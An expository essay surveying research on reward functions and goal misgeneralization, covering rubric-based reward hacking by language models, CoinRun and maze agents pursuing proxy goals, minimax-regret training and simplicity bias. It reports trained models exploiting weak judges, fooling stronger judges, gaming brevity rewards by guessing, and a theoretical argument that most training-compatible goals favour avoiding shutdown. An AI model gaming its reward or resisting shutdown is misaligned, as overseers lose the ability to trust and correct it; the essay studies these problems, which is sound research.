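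Skalse and colleagues conclude that a reward for a narrow task is hackable with respect to people's broader values. But the theorem also applies to long rewards. A reward with a thousand terms is hackable if one slightly wrong weight changes the ranking of any two policies, so the theorem isn't a reason to prefer long rewards to short ones. It also doesn't show that hacking will happen. They note that a dishwashing reward is hackable under their definition because some policy could solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, but an agent is unlikely to come across that policy while learning to wash dishes.

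Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, estimated how often optimizing a proxy eventually lowers the true reward. They generated random true rewards in many small simulated environments, made proxies at various distances from them, and optimized each proxy increasingly hard. The true reward eventually fell in 19.3% of the experiments. This was less likely when the proxy was closer to the true reward, as measured by the angle between them. How close a short reward is to the true reward depends on what it leaves out.

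### Rubrics and learned judges

For many tasks, no short reward comes close to capturing what makes an output good. A good answer to a medical question has to be accurate and relevant, and what it should contain depends on the question. Developers of language models therefore often write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, and have another language model judge which criteria an answer meets. Researchers disagree about whether the extra detail helps. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) attributes much reward hacking to rewards that are "too compressed" and recommends rubrics as a remedy. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that each added shaping component gives the policy something new to exploit.

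Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found two separate problems when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions. One was that the judge gave credit that stronger models rejected. To measure this, they had three stronger models check the criteria that the trained model had just begun to get credit for. On medical questions, the share of this new credit that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with a weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a strong one.

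The other problem was the rubrics. Their long lists of criteria left out much of what matters, as a short reward might have, and a better judge didn't fix this. When the three stronger models used the rubrics, they preferred the answers of the model trained with the strong judge on 85.8% of medical prompts. When they judged overall quality without the rubrics, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but they were also wordier, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, and less than 9% rewarded avoiding something.

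Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, reduced errors in a reward by making it more complicated. They split each answer into units of about a sentence and had a judge decide whether each was both necessary and correct. They then combined the fraction that passed with the rubric score, using a weighted harmonic mean, which is low if either part is low. Judged without the rubric, the model trained on the rubric score alone beat the untrained model on 10.6% of medical prompts. The model trained on the new reward won on 68.0% and still covered the rubric about as well.

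The harmonic mean may matter as much as the added check. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that under the usual weighted sum, an answer that misses a critical criterion can make up the points by meeting easier ones. One alternative it considers is grouping criteria so that an answer earns credit only if it meets all of them.

A judge's mistakes can also affect a model's answers to questions outside its training set. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know." An answer earned 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if not, and abstaining earned 0.5. The 750 training questions included 12 about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly. A judge set to be strict rejected 11 of those answers. After training, on new questions, the model refused to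 name 98% of the former-state capitals it could name before. It still named nearly all present-day capitals. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know," the model gave the right answer for 94% of the capitals it had refused to name.

To confirm the cause, they used a more lenient grader and changed only the 12 verdicts by hand, which raised refusals from 5% to 90%. By contrast, errors about single answers hardly affected new questions. The trained models also refused more often than their judges' scoring called for. Llama refused most of the questions about capitals of former states for which its own judge would have accepted an answer, so even someone who knew exactly how the judge scored each answer would have underestimated the refusals.

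The judge's complexity didn't cause the refusals. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much stronger model, caused none as the judge, and a plain answer key caused them for at most 2% of the capitals. A majority vote of five small judges didn't help, because they were uncertain in the same cases. The remedy that worked without an answer key was to reward the model for giving whichever answer most of its own samples had agreed on before training, though this lost about one capital in ten.

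Developers can also look for problems during training. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of methods for doing this, reports that an auditing agent that couldn't see the judge flagged all six training runs in which the policy had exploited its reward. Checking against a stronger judge can also help, but it can fail. The review describes policies trained with judges that reason before scoring, whose outputs fooled the stronger judge as well.

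### Comparing simple and composite rewards directly

Few experiments compare a simple reward with a composite one while keeping the task, network and data fixed. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo et al., 2026) comes closest. It describes two runs that trained the model Qwen3-4B on math problems. One run rewarded only correct answers, while the other gave equal weight to correctness and to keeping the answer under 200 tokens (word fragments). On new problems, the model rewarded only for correctness found a correct answer within four attempts 63.4% of the time. The model trained with both rewards had learned to skip the reasoning and guess, so its answers averaged 9 tokens and it succeeded 22.0% of the time.

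Brevity took over because it is so much easier to achieve than correctness. Giving it less weight didn't reliably help, because of how the training method calculates the advantage. The method, GRPO, samples a group of answers to the same problem, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose none of eight answers is correct and just one is short. If brevity has weight $w$, the short answer has an advantage of

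$$\frac{w - w/8}{w\sqrt{7}/8} = \sqrt{7} \approx 2.65$$

The weight cancels out, so on hard problems a brevity reward of 0.1 pushes as strongly as one of 0.5.

Li and colleagues had more success when they counted brevity only if the answer was correct. This reward uses the same two terms, but the model reached 58.1%, with answers 44% shorter than those of the model trained on correctness alone. With three rewards, they also tried dropping criteria at random during training, the remedy in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), but it didn't prevent the collapse. Rewarding correctness alone still gave the highest accuracy, which supports the weak reading. However, most of the damage came from adding the two terms together, and counting brevity only for correct answers avoided it.

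Agents in simulated environments often perform better when trained with a more complicated reward. In *ERA* (2025), success on unseen long planning tasks rose from 46% with a reward for success alone to 60% with added rewards for subgoals and good behavior. Adding only one of the two raised success by at most three points. *SA-VLA* (2026) reports that dense rewards, given at every step, made a robot policy learn faster and more steadily under spatial changes. In *From Sparse to Dense* (2025), agents that began with sparse rewards and later received dense ones reached unseen goal positions in a maze faster than agents trained with other reward schemes.

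All of these experiments measured how well the agents performed, not which goals they had learned. No published experiment appears to have varied only the reward's complexity and then tested the agents in new situations to see which goals they had learned.

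## Why one simple reward fits many goals

Even a correct reward function can fail to determine which goal an agent learns, because different goals can earn the same rewards. For example, if a coin always lies next to a wall, an agent that heads for the wall earns as much reward as one that heads for the coin.

### Two features and one reward

A simple example is an agent that can go left or right. It scores each direction by adding up weights for what it sees there, $\theta_c$ for a coin and $\theta_w$ for a wall, and softmax turns the two scores into probabilities. Both weights start at 0. In every training level, the coin and the wall are on the right, and there is nothing on the left. The designer's code gives the agent a reward of 1 for getting the coin, which it does by going right.

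When the agent goes right, the policy-gradient update changes the weight of each feature $i$ by

$$\Delta\theta_i = \alpha\,(R-b)\,\big(1-\pi(\text{right})\big)\,x_i$$

where $x_i$ is 1 if the feature is on the right and 0 if it isn't. With a learning rate of 1 and a baseline of 0.5, as in the earlier example of the fork, both weights rise by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the probability of going right rises to 0.62. Later updates have different sizes, but each one changes both weights by the same amount. By the time the agent goes right 99% of the time, each weight is about 2.3.

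With the coin on the left and the wall on the right, both directions score 2.3, so the agent chooses at random. If the designer had written the reward for the wall instead, every update would have used the same numbers and produced the same weights.

The reward in this example affects only the sum of the weights, so training preserves any initial difference between them. An agent that starts with a weight of 0 for the coin and 1 for the wall still has a wall weight that is higher by 1 after training, and it goes to the wall 73% of the time when the coin and the wall are apart.

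Brown and Young's model of their maze agents has the same structure. The direction of each update depends on the goal object's features and how strongly the network responds to each. If training runs long enough, it stops when the object's total value reaches a fixed level. If that level is 4, every pair of weights on coins and walls that adds up to 4 fits the training equally well, and these pairs form a line. The line includes 4 and 0, an agent that pursues only coins, and 0 and 4, an agent that pursues only walls. It also includes 10 and −6, an agent that pursues coins and avoids walls. If the network responds equally to both features, training moves the weights to the nearest point on the line. From a start at 0 and 0, that point is 2 and 2. Real networks rarely respond equally to two features, and this difference is one of the things that can determine which pair training reaches.

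### The set of goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, define a general version of this line. They divide states into those the agent visits in training and those it doesn't, and represent a goal as a reward for each state. A goal belongs to the training-compatible goal set if, in every visited state, the trained agent's action is the best one for that goal. For CoinRun, they describe two types of goal in this set, one that rewards reaching the coin and one that rewards reaching the end of the level.

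There are many variants of each type, because training doesn't constrain the rewards for states that the agent never visits. Suppose the agent can't reach 20 states from any training level. If each can have a reward of 0 or 1, over a million combinations are compatible with the same behavior in training. A shorter reward function wouldn't reduce this number, because the number depends only on how many states the agent hasn't visited.

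*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* calls a training environment ambiguous between two goals if the same policies are optimal for both in all the training conditions. Suppose the environment is ambiguous between the designer's goal and another goal, and in some new condition every optimal policy for the other goal does very badly on the designer's. The paper proves a lemma that if every agent that is optimal in training is a possible result of the training method, then one possible result is an agent that pursues the other goal in the new condition.

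In one of the paper's examples, an AI learns to label computer code as correct or incorrect. An engineer supplies the training labels, all of which are right. The AI could get a point for each label it matches, which is a very simple reward. An AI that reports whether the code is correct will earn every point, but so will an AI that reports what the engineer would think. The two differ only on code with flaws the engineer would miss.

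The lemma shows that a bad outcome is possible, but not how likely it is. It assumes that the training method has no bias among agents that do equally well in training, but real methods do. A designer who knew that a certain kind of network always learns about coins before walls could rule out the wall-seeker in advance. The lemma also assumes optimal behavior in training, but real agents are only close to optimal, which allows even more goals.

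Krakovna and Kramar calculate a minimum share of compatible goals that would lead an agent to avoid shutdown. They assume that training is equally likely to pick any goal in the compatible set, and they consider a new state in which the agent can either shut down or carry on. Any compatible goal that makes shutting down the best choice can be turned into a new goal by swapping the reward for being shut down with the reward for some other unvisited state to which the agent can keep returning. An agent with the new goal can collect the higher reward repeatedly by staying active, so it will avoid shutdown. The new goal is also compatible with training, because the swap involves only unvisited states. If $n$ states can be used for the swap, at least $n$ goals favor staying active for each one that favors shutting down, so the share that favors staying active is at least $n/(n+1)$. With nine such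 states, that share is at least 90%.

The proof assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, that no reward is negative, that the agent cares enough about the distant future, and that it can't get from the new state back to any state it visited in training. It also assumes that the agent can't reach the unvisited states during training, because otherwise changing their rewards could change the best action in training. Under these assumptions, one can predict something about the agent without knowing its goal. But the prediction doesn't depend on the training reward, so the lower bound of $n/(n+1)$ is the same whether that reward is one line long or a thousand.

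### CoinRun and its companion experiments

Koch, Langosco and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), using very simple rewards. In CoinRun, a game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the agent starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to a coin at the far right. It gets a fixed reward for collecting the coin and nothing for anything else. Koch and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps.

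Koch and colleagues then moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach. The agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, collecting the coin only by accident. The training levels had varied in many ways, but the coin had always been at the end. The researchers note that this kind of failure requires some variety in training. An agent that trains on too few layouts tends to memorize sequences of moves, so it can't play a new level competently.

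Further tests showed that the agent had not quite learned to reach the wall at the end either. Its network had two outputs, a policy and a value function that helped to train the policy. Koch and colleagues looked at the value estimates for 950 images from different stages of the levels. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. They then made the end wall permeable. The value function gave its highest estimates just before the wall, but in all 114 cases the policy kept moving the agent right, through and past the wall. So a single reward had led to two substitutes for the coin within one network, the wall for the value function and moving right for the policy.

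In another experiment, an agent got a reward for reaching a piece of cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When Koch and colleagues put the cheese somewhere else, the agent ignored it and went to the corner.

They also built a maze in which the agent was rewarded for reaching a yellow gem, which was placed at random each time so that the agent couldn't rely on location. Afterward the agent had to choose between a yellow star and a red gem. It occasionally got stuck in a corner, but otherwise it almost always went to the star. Either choice is consistent with the original reward, because a reward for yellow gems doesn't determine whether color or shape matters more. Brown and Young's agents got a similar reward in similar mazes and generally favored shape. The form of the reward therefore isn't enough to predict which of the two features an agent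 will favor.

In the last experiment, the agent learned to value a means to the reward. It moved through a maze with keys and chests and got a reward for each chest it opened. Opening a chest used up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed what it was already carrying.

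These failures are evidence against the strong reading of the simplicity claim. They do not count against the weak reading, that simple rewards match the designer's intentions better, because none of them came from a mistake in the reward. A forecaster who knew only the CoinRun reward would probably have predicted that the agent would go for the coin. One who had also seen the training levels could have narrowed the possibilities to the coin, the wall and moving right, but the reward would not have helped them choose among these.

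An agent in *CoinRun* (2023) supports the same conclusion, although it learned the intended goal of going for the coin. It trained on the usual levels with the usual reward, then kept learning, without any information about reward, in levels where the coin was elsewhere. Its reward function was the same as the standard agent's, so the difference in their goals must have come from the learning method and the extra experience.

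### Moving the coin in some training levels

Varying the coin's position during training helps. Koch and colleagues trained more agents with the coin in a random place in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of the levels. Even at 2%, the agents ran past the coin only about a third as often as those that had always found it at the end. When *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over only the rightmost fifth of each training level, the agent learned to collect coins anywhere in a level. So training doesn't have to cover every place the coin might later be, as long as the coin is sometimes away from the end of the level.

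The two-feature agent shows why a few levels can be enough. An ordinary level changes both weights by the same amount, so ordinary levels never change the difference between them. A level with the coin on the left and the wall on the right does. The first time the agent goes left there and gets the reward, the coin's weight rises by 0.25 and the wall's weight falls by 0.25. After about 50 such levels, the agent chooses the coin 99% of the time. If these levels make up 2% of the total, the agent sees 50 of them in about 2,500 levels, a small part of the 100,000 in the CoinRun experiment.

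Training corrects the agent more slowly if it already has a strong habit of going to the wall, because it will seldom reach a coin placed elsewhere and get the reward that would change the habit. This is a reason to make levels with the coin away from the wall common early in training, but the designer may not know that those are the levels to include. In CoinRun, somebody had to notice that the coin was always at the end. A more realistic environment may have hundreds of features that correlate with the reward, and nobody may have a list of them.

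### Training on the worst cases

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* studies a way to find these levels without knowing the proxy goal in advance. It calls a level "distinguishing" if an agent that pursues the proxy goal can perform poorly on the true goal there. Standard training maximizes the average reward, so distinguishing levels can have little effect on it when they are rare.

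Suppose the score in a level runs from 0 to 1, and the goal is a piece of cheese that lies away from its usual corner in 1% of the levels. An agent that always goes to the corner scores nothing in those levels, so it averages 0.01 below the best possible score. Training never reaches the exact optimum, and if it can stop at any agent within 0.02 of the best average, it can stop at this one. If the cheese is later away from the corner in 90% of levels, the same agent loses 0.9 on average. The paper proves more generally that if the share of training levels that distinguish the goal from a proxy, such as the corner, is no larger than the allowed shortfall from the best average, some policy within that shortfall pursues the proxy perfectly.

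The proposed remedy uses regret, which is the gap between the best possible score in a level and the policy's own score:

$$G(\pi;\text{level}) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\text{level}) - V(\pi;\text{level})$$

An adversary, which is another part of the training program, picks the levels where the current policy has the most regret, and the policy trains on them. The corner-seeker has a regret of 1 on every level where it misses cheese it could have reached, so the adversary keeps picking those levels, however rare they were originally. The aim, known as minimax regret, is to make the highest regret as low as possible.

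This works in theory because a policy that acts optimally in every level has no regret, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is 0. If training gets within 0.02 of that, the policy's regret is at most 0.02 in each level, and so in any mix of these levels it meets later. Having the adversary look for high regret works better than having it look for low scores, because low scores might lead it to pick levels where the cheese is walled off. Every policy scores 0 in those levels, so the policy would learn nothing from them.

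In its basic form, the theorem assumes that the policy can observe everything relevant about the level. It covers only levels the adversary could have picked, and it requires the reward to be correct in them. This last requirement may indirectly favor simple rewards, because an adversary will find strange levels, where a one-line rule that checks the simulator's list of objects is probably more reliable than a learned judge. But such a rule excludes the corner-seeker only once training includes those levels.

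The paper's experiments in three grid worlds partly confirmed the theory. The share of distinguishing levels ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with further runs at 0% and 100%. In a version of the cheese maze and a version of keys and chests, ordinary training produced proxy-seeking agents until the share reached about 10%. In the third grid world, where the cheese usually lay on a dish and the proxy was to reach the dish, a share of about 1% was enough to prevent this. Training for much longer helped slightly.

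The methods that used regret mostly worked with fewer distinguishing levels. When the cheese was usually in the corner, all of them worked with 1% distinguishing levels. The most advanced method, which makes small random edits to levels to create similar ones, worked in all three worlds at every share above zero, provided it had the true best score for each level.

Outside such small worlds, the best possible score is usually unknown, so the method has to estimate it. One estimate is the highest score the agent has achieved in the level. With this estimate, the level-editing method did worse than ordinary training on keys and chests. The distinguishing levels had 10 keys and only 3 chests, so the agent seldom got a high score there by chance, and the method underestimated how much the agent could still improve. The regret methods also had trouble when there were no distinguishing levels to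 start with, although the level-editing method could succeed if its edits created some.

### Whether trained networks have such goals at all

Turner objects to the assumption that a trained agent learns a goal from the training-compatible set. He raised this in a discussion of Krakovna and Kramar's result, which builds on power-seeking theorems he had co-written and come to regret. He argued that updating a network with rewards gives no reason to expect the network to represent and maximize a reward function of its own.

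He also argued that the assumption leads to poor predictions. Most of the compatible reward functions are bizarre outside the training situations. One might reward only standing in the bottom left square of a new maze. If training picked among them at random, agents would behave arbitrarily in new mazes. Instead, a cheese-seeking maze network that Turner studied tended to go to the area where the cheese had been in training and look for it there, as he had predicted.

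Krakovna agreed that the compatible set doesn't generally predict what an agent will do in new situations, but said it can still predict a tendency to avoid shutdown. Another participant replied that an agent can act optimally for some reward function even if nothing in its network represents one. Turner answered that one can nearly always find a reward function that fits an agent's behavior after the fact, but that this doesn't help predict the behavior. He seems to be right. The CoinRun agent also somewhat supports his doubts about a single internal goal, since its policy and value function favored different things.

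*Misgeneralization as a misnomer* describes another way an agent can do well in training without learning anything like the intended goal. An AI might tell people jokes and buy them flowers because a balance of other desires, such as for energy and memory, happens to produce this behavior. It would be misleading to say that this AI learned the goal of making people happy and then misgeneralized it, because it never had that goal.

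If Turner is right, the figure of $n/(n+1)$ is no guide to how likely trained agents are to avoid shutdown, because it treats all compatible goals as equally likely. The reward is still ambiguous, though, because the ambiguity doesn't depend on the agent having goals. The two-feature agent has only two weights and no representation of a goal, and the reward still couldn't distinguish the coin from the wall. A reward also can't distinguish two policies that act identically in training, no matter how differently they act elsewhere.

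Koch and colleagues attribute a goal to an agent when doing so helps predict its behavior, so their experiments don't depend on whether the network represents the goal. They used artificial paths through a grid to show that this can be a meaningful test. For each path, they calculated the probability that it came from a goal-seeking agent rather than from fixed responses to the surroundings. The probability was 0.9999 for a path that led to the goal's former location, but only 0.07 for a path from a policy that got lost after starting in a new place.

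Turner's objection makes forecasting harder in one respect. If an agent has several learned tendencies rather than a single goal, a forecaster has to identify them and also work out how strong each one is in a given situation. In the two-feature example, training with the same reward from two different starting points gave equal strengths of 2.3 in one case and strengths that differed by 1 in the other.

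## Which of the fitting goals a network learns

Which of several equally rewarded goals an agent learns depends largely on how easily its network learns each of them. Neural networks tend to learn the simpler functions among those that fit their training data, a tendency researchers call simplicity bias. This bias does not by itself mean that a simple reward will lead to a simple, predictable goal, because a reward with a short rule may not correspond to a goal that the network can easily compute from what it observes.

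A network can learn a goal that is simpler for it than the intended one, whether the reward function is short or long. The CoinRun reward is a single line about a coin, but moving right is an even simpler goal for the network because it doesn't require recognizing anything on the screen. A driving reward might have fifty terms that all happen to favor slow driving on the training roads, and an agent trained on it could learn the very simple goal of driving slowly.

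### Bits for the rule and bits for the data

One way to make "simpler for the network" precise is to count bits. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a problem of sending a message. Suppose someone already has the inputs of a dataset, such as a set of images, and needs the correct answers. The sender can first describe a rule that predicts the answers, and then send whatever corrections the rule needs. For a rule $p$ and $N$ examples, the expected length of the message is

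$$\text{total bits} = L(p) + N\,d(p)$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the rule and $d(p)$ is the average number of bits still needed per example. The theory predicts that a network will learn the rule with the lowest total. When there are few examples, the cost of the rule matters most, so a crude but cheap rule wins. As $N$ grows, the cost of the corrections takes over.

As a made-up example, suppose "the reward is at the wall" takes 100 bits, and "the reward is at the coin" takes 600 because the network has to learn what coins look like. If the coin is at the wall in 98% of levels, the wall rule also takes about 0.14 bits of correction per level, while the coin rule takes none. The wall rule then takes about 241 bits in total for 1,000 levels, far less than 600, but about 1,514 for 10,000 levels. The coin rule starts to use fewer bits at about 3,500 levels, or at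 about 1,070 if the coin is away from the wall in 10% of levels.

If the coin is always at the wall, neither rule needs corrections, and the wall rule stays 500 bits shorter however many levels there are. This calculation doesn't use the length of the designer's reward function.

Marty and colleagues tested the theory on networks that had to judge whether a handwritten digit was less than or greater than 5. Each digit's color was correlated with the correct answer, and each image had a small pattern of pixels, called a watermark, along its right edge. A network could use the watermarks only by memorizing many different patterns.

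To estimate how complex each feature is, the researchers trained networks on images in which they had shuffled all the other features, and added up the extra prediction error before the network had learned the feature. In this theory, a feature is simple if a network learns it from few examples. They used these estimates to calculate the dataset size at which networks should switch from one rule to another, and then trained new networks on datasets of many sizes. With little data the networks relied on color, and with more data they relied on the shape of the digit. Across all versions of the task, the calculated and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. The networks switched gradually, though, because a real network can use some of both features.

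More data also made some networks worse. When the watermarks predicted the answer better than the digits did, networks relied on the digits at intermediate dataset sizes and on the watermarks at larger ones. Networks that rely on the watermarks would fail on images with unfamiliar ones. A designer who wants the network to use the digit would then need enough data to rule out color, but not so much that the network learns to rely on the watermarks.

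This is about the best anyone can currently forecast what a network will learn, but it required measuring how fast that kind of network learns each feature, because nobody could have predicted the switching points from a description of the task alone. The experiments also used supervised learning, in which the network gets the correct answer for every example in a fixed dataset. An agent trained with reward partly determines its own data, since it gets rewards only for what it tries.

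### Simple for which learner?

Researchers don't agree on what makes a feature simple. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) lists several proposals, including features that need few straight-line pieces to separate the answers, that vary slowly across inputs, or that a small network can learn. Paren instead uses two properties from earlier work, predictivity (how often a feature gives the right answer) and availability (how easily a network learns to use it).

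Paren's experiments used a feature that is easy to state but hard to learn. Each example is a string of bits, and the answer depends on whether a hidden half of the positions contains an odd or even number of ones. One sentence can describe this rule for strings of any length, but it becomes much harder for networks to learn as the strings get longer.

Paren trained two kinds of network on this problem: transformers, the type used in language models, and multilayer perceptrons, which are plain stacks of layers. The transformers did better when some of the training answers were wrong, while the perceptrons did better on long strings, especially with more data. So the same two features could rank differently for different networks. But the transformers also had about 35 times as many parameters and used different training settings, so architecture may not explain these differences.

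Paren also found a case where more data made learning worse, but for a different reason than in the watermark experiment. With 10,000 training updates and strings of 18 bits, a transformer trained on 8,000 examples got 75.7% of new strings right. One trained on 80,000 examples got 50.1%, no better than guessing. It got only 50.6% on its training data, so it had barely begun to fit it. When Paren increased the number of updates in proportion to the data, the transformer with 80,000 examples got everything right. Counting bits shows which rule is worth learning, but training may end before the network learns it.

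The order of the examples matters too, although the bit count ignores it. In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 207 people sort pictures of bugs into two groups. The bugs had three features with two possible values each. One feature was enough to classify six of the eight kinds of bug, and the other two kinds were exceptions. The researchers also trained a separate small network on each person's sequence of 240 pictures.

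Every sequence showed each kind of bug equally often, but the timing of the exceptions differed. When exceptions became more common over time, 51.4% of the networks learned to follow both the rule and its exceptions. When the exceptions were spread evenly, 41.3% did, and when they were common at first and then disappeared, 29.2% did. The corresponding figures for people were 65.3%, 44.4% and 19.4%. Rubruck and colleagues explain that once a network stops using a feature, that feature produces almost no activity in the network, so later training does little to restore its use.

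These results seem to conflict with the advice to make levels with a misplaced coin common early in training. But these learners were told the right answer after every picture, so they couldn't miss an exception, whereas an agent that always runs to the wall may never touch a coin that lies elsewhere. The learners who saw many exceptions early also seem to have forgotten them once they stopped appearing, which wouldn't happen if the designer kept some levels with a misplaced coin in the training.

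### Whether training favors compact values

Simplicity bias could still help a forecaster if it left only a few goals an agent could learn. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth has argued for something close to this. He points out that a compact policy needs only some of a network's parameters and leaves the others free to vary, so more networks implement it.

For example, take a network with 100 parameters that are each 0 or 1. If a policy requires particular values for 20 of them, $2^{80}$ networks implement it. If another policy requires particular values for 30, only $2^{70}$ do. If both policies fit the training equally well and training amounts to a random draw from the networks that fit, training is about 1,000 times as likely to produce the first, more compact policy as the second. Wentworth infers that a trained agent's values will come from a fairly small set of simple things.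 He guesses that human values come from tens of simple proxies and that machine learning would produce even fewer.

Wentworth expects the agent's values to correlate almost perfectly with reward during training, but he says several equally compact proxies might do so, so he doesn't conclude that the agent will value whatever the designer rewarded. His argument still gives simple rewards a possible advantage. If a network can represent the rewarded feature compactly, the intended goal is at least one of the likely candidates. If the reward has a thousand exceptions, the agent will probably learn a simpler approximation, and the forecaster would have to guess which. But a reward that is short in code may not be compact inside the network, and the advantage depends on the latter.

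The essay *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* (2022) disputes another part of Wentworth's argument. He wrote that one can probably rule out an agent driven by a loose collection of tendencies, each triggered by certain situations, because a search process with a simple objective is much more compact. The essay argues that a program with a short description can be very slow. For example, shuffling a list at random until it is in order is a sorting method that takes very few words to describe but is far too slow for long lists.

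A network has a fixed amount of computation for choosing each action. Comparing many possible plans would use computation that could have gone into better rules of thumb, so the essay argues that training may well produce a bundle of such rules. It allows for exceptions in environments with few regularities, such as randomly generated mazes, where searching may work at least as well as any shortcut.

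Wentworth answered that he was using "search" broadly, to mean any general method that takes in a problem and returns a solution, which needn't involve trying options one by one. People solve hard problems mostly by thinking about subproblems and analogies, and he counts that as search. This answers the objection about brute force but makes his conclusion less specific. A general problem-solver could serve many goals, and another participant in the same debate pointed out that a compact program could generate different goals for different situations. One participant who found Wentworth's view intuitive knew of no direct evidence that search with a simple objective is more compact than a bundle of rules of thumb.

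### A hundred agents with the same reward

If compactness alone determined the goal, agents with the same network, reward and type of environment should all learn the same goal. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by training more than 1,000 maze agents. The agents in each set-up, usually 100, differed only in their random seed, a number that determined the network's initial weights and the training mazes. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the goal.

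Ramanauskas and Şimşek began with a variant of Koch and colleagues' gem experiment, in which agents learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. The agents reliably chose the gem, which suggested that color affected their choice more than shape did. But Ramanauskas and Şimşek noticed that the program shrank each picture before passing it to the agent, which made lines disappear about half the time and gems only about 20% of the time. Some agents may have chosen the gem because the line was missing from the picture they received.

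They therefore built smaller mazes in which both objects were always visible, and tested each agent in 1,000 new ones. Most agents still strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, though several had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line and others still preferred the gem. Nearly all the agents could still find their way through the mazes. Some seemed to choose by shape and others by color, although all had been trained with the same reward.

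Ramanauskas and Şimşek trace much of this to how computers store color. The network receives each picture as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is bright in both the red and green grids, so an agent can find a yellow line by using either. On a black background, an agent that uses only the green grid can't see a red line, but a green line looks exactly like the yellow line it was trained to reach. An apparent preference for shape may therefore come from which of the two grids the agent happened to use.

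To test this, they trained 100 agents on black backgrounds and had them choose between a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. Those that preferred the green line also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line, as the explanation predicts. But this relationship accounted for only 56% of the variation between agents. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it seems to have learned something about shape as well.

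Another result remains unexplained. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where the line appears in only one grid. They expected these agents to agree, but when the agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, about half chose each.

A few agents can also differ greatly from the rest. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one both navigated well and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. When another had to choose between pure red, green or blue lines, it did worse than an agent moving at random.

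A forecaster who knew everything about the reward, the network and the training program, but not the seed, could at best have predicted what share of agents would make each choice. Such a prediction is useful to a designer who trains many agents, but much less so to one who trains a single expensive system. The seed affected both the initial weights and the training mazes, so the experiment doesn't show which of them caused the agents to choose differently.

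### What Brown and Young's agents valued

Brown and Young varied the rewarded object instead of the seed. Twelve of their 298 agents each trained on one of 12 goal objects, which came in three colors and four shapes. The researchers then copied these agents and trained the copies further on each of eight red or black objects, for another 96 agents. The remaining 190 trained in mazes that also contained a distractor, an object that had no effect on the reward. Each stage of training lasted 3 million steps.

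The agents' preference for shape over color depended on the particular shape and color. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects. An agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds. Agents trained on black objects relied mostly on shape, perhaps because the maze walls were black too. Equally simple rewards, such as "reach the red cross" and "reach the red diamond", can therefore teach agents to rely on different kinds of features.

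This also helps explain why Koch and colleagues' agents favored color. Their images were 64 pixels wide and could show mazes up to 25 squares across, so an object was only two or three pixels wide and high. In Brown and Young's mazes, each object was 16 by 16 pixels. Shape can hardly be salient to an agent that can't make it out, so salience depends on the images as well as the network.

Values from the first stage persisted through the second. For example, an agent that had first learned to reach a blue diamond, and then learned to reach a cross of another color, still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although neither had brought it any reward for 3 million steps. Agents trained on a wider variety of features also pursued more of the test objects.

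Old values could also keep new ones from forming. When an agent trained on a red diamond was then trained on a red cross, it came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. Because it already valued red, it was already reaching the new goal, so training taught it little about the goal's shape. Psychologists see a similar effect, called blocking, in animals.

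### Working out an update by hand

Brown and Young's method for forecasting these preferences gives each agent a list of ten hidden weights, $w$. A table of constants, $S$, turns the weights into values for the ten colors and shapes, and an object's value is the sum of the values of its color and shape. If an object's features are written as a list $\phi$ of ones and zeros, its value is $\phi \cdot Sw$. Training on a goal object without a distractor, for long enough, changes the weights from $w_0$ to

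$$w = w_0 + \frac{1/\tau - \phi \cdot S w_0}{\lVert S^{T}\phi\rVert^2}\; S^{T}\phi$$

Training stops once the goal object's value reaches $1/\tau$. The numerator is the value the object still lacks, and the rest of the formula divides it among the object's features, with more going to the more salient ones.

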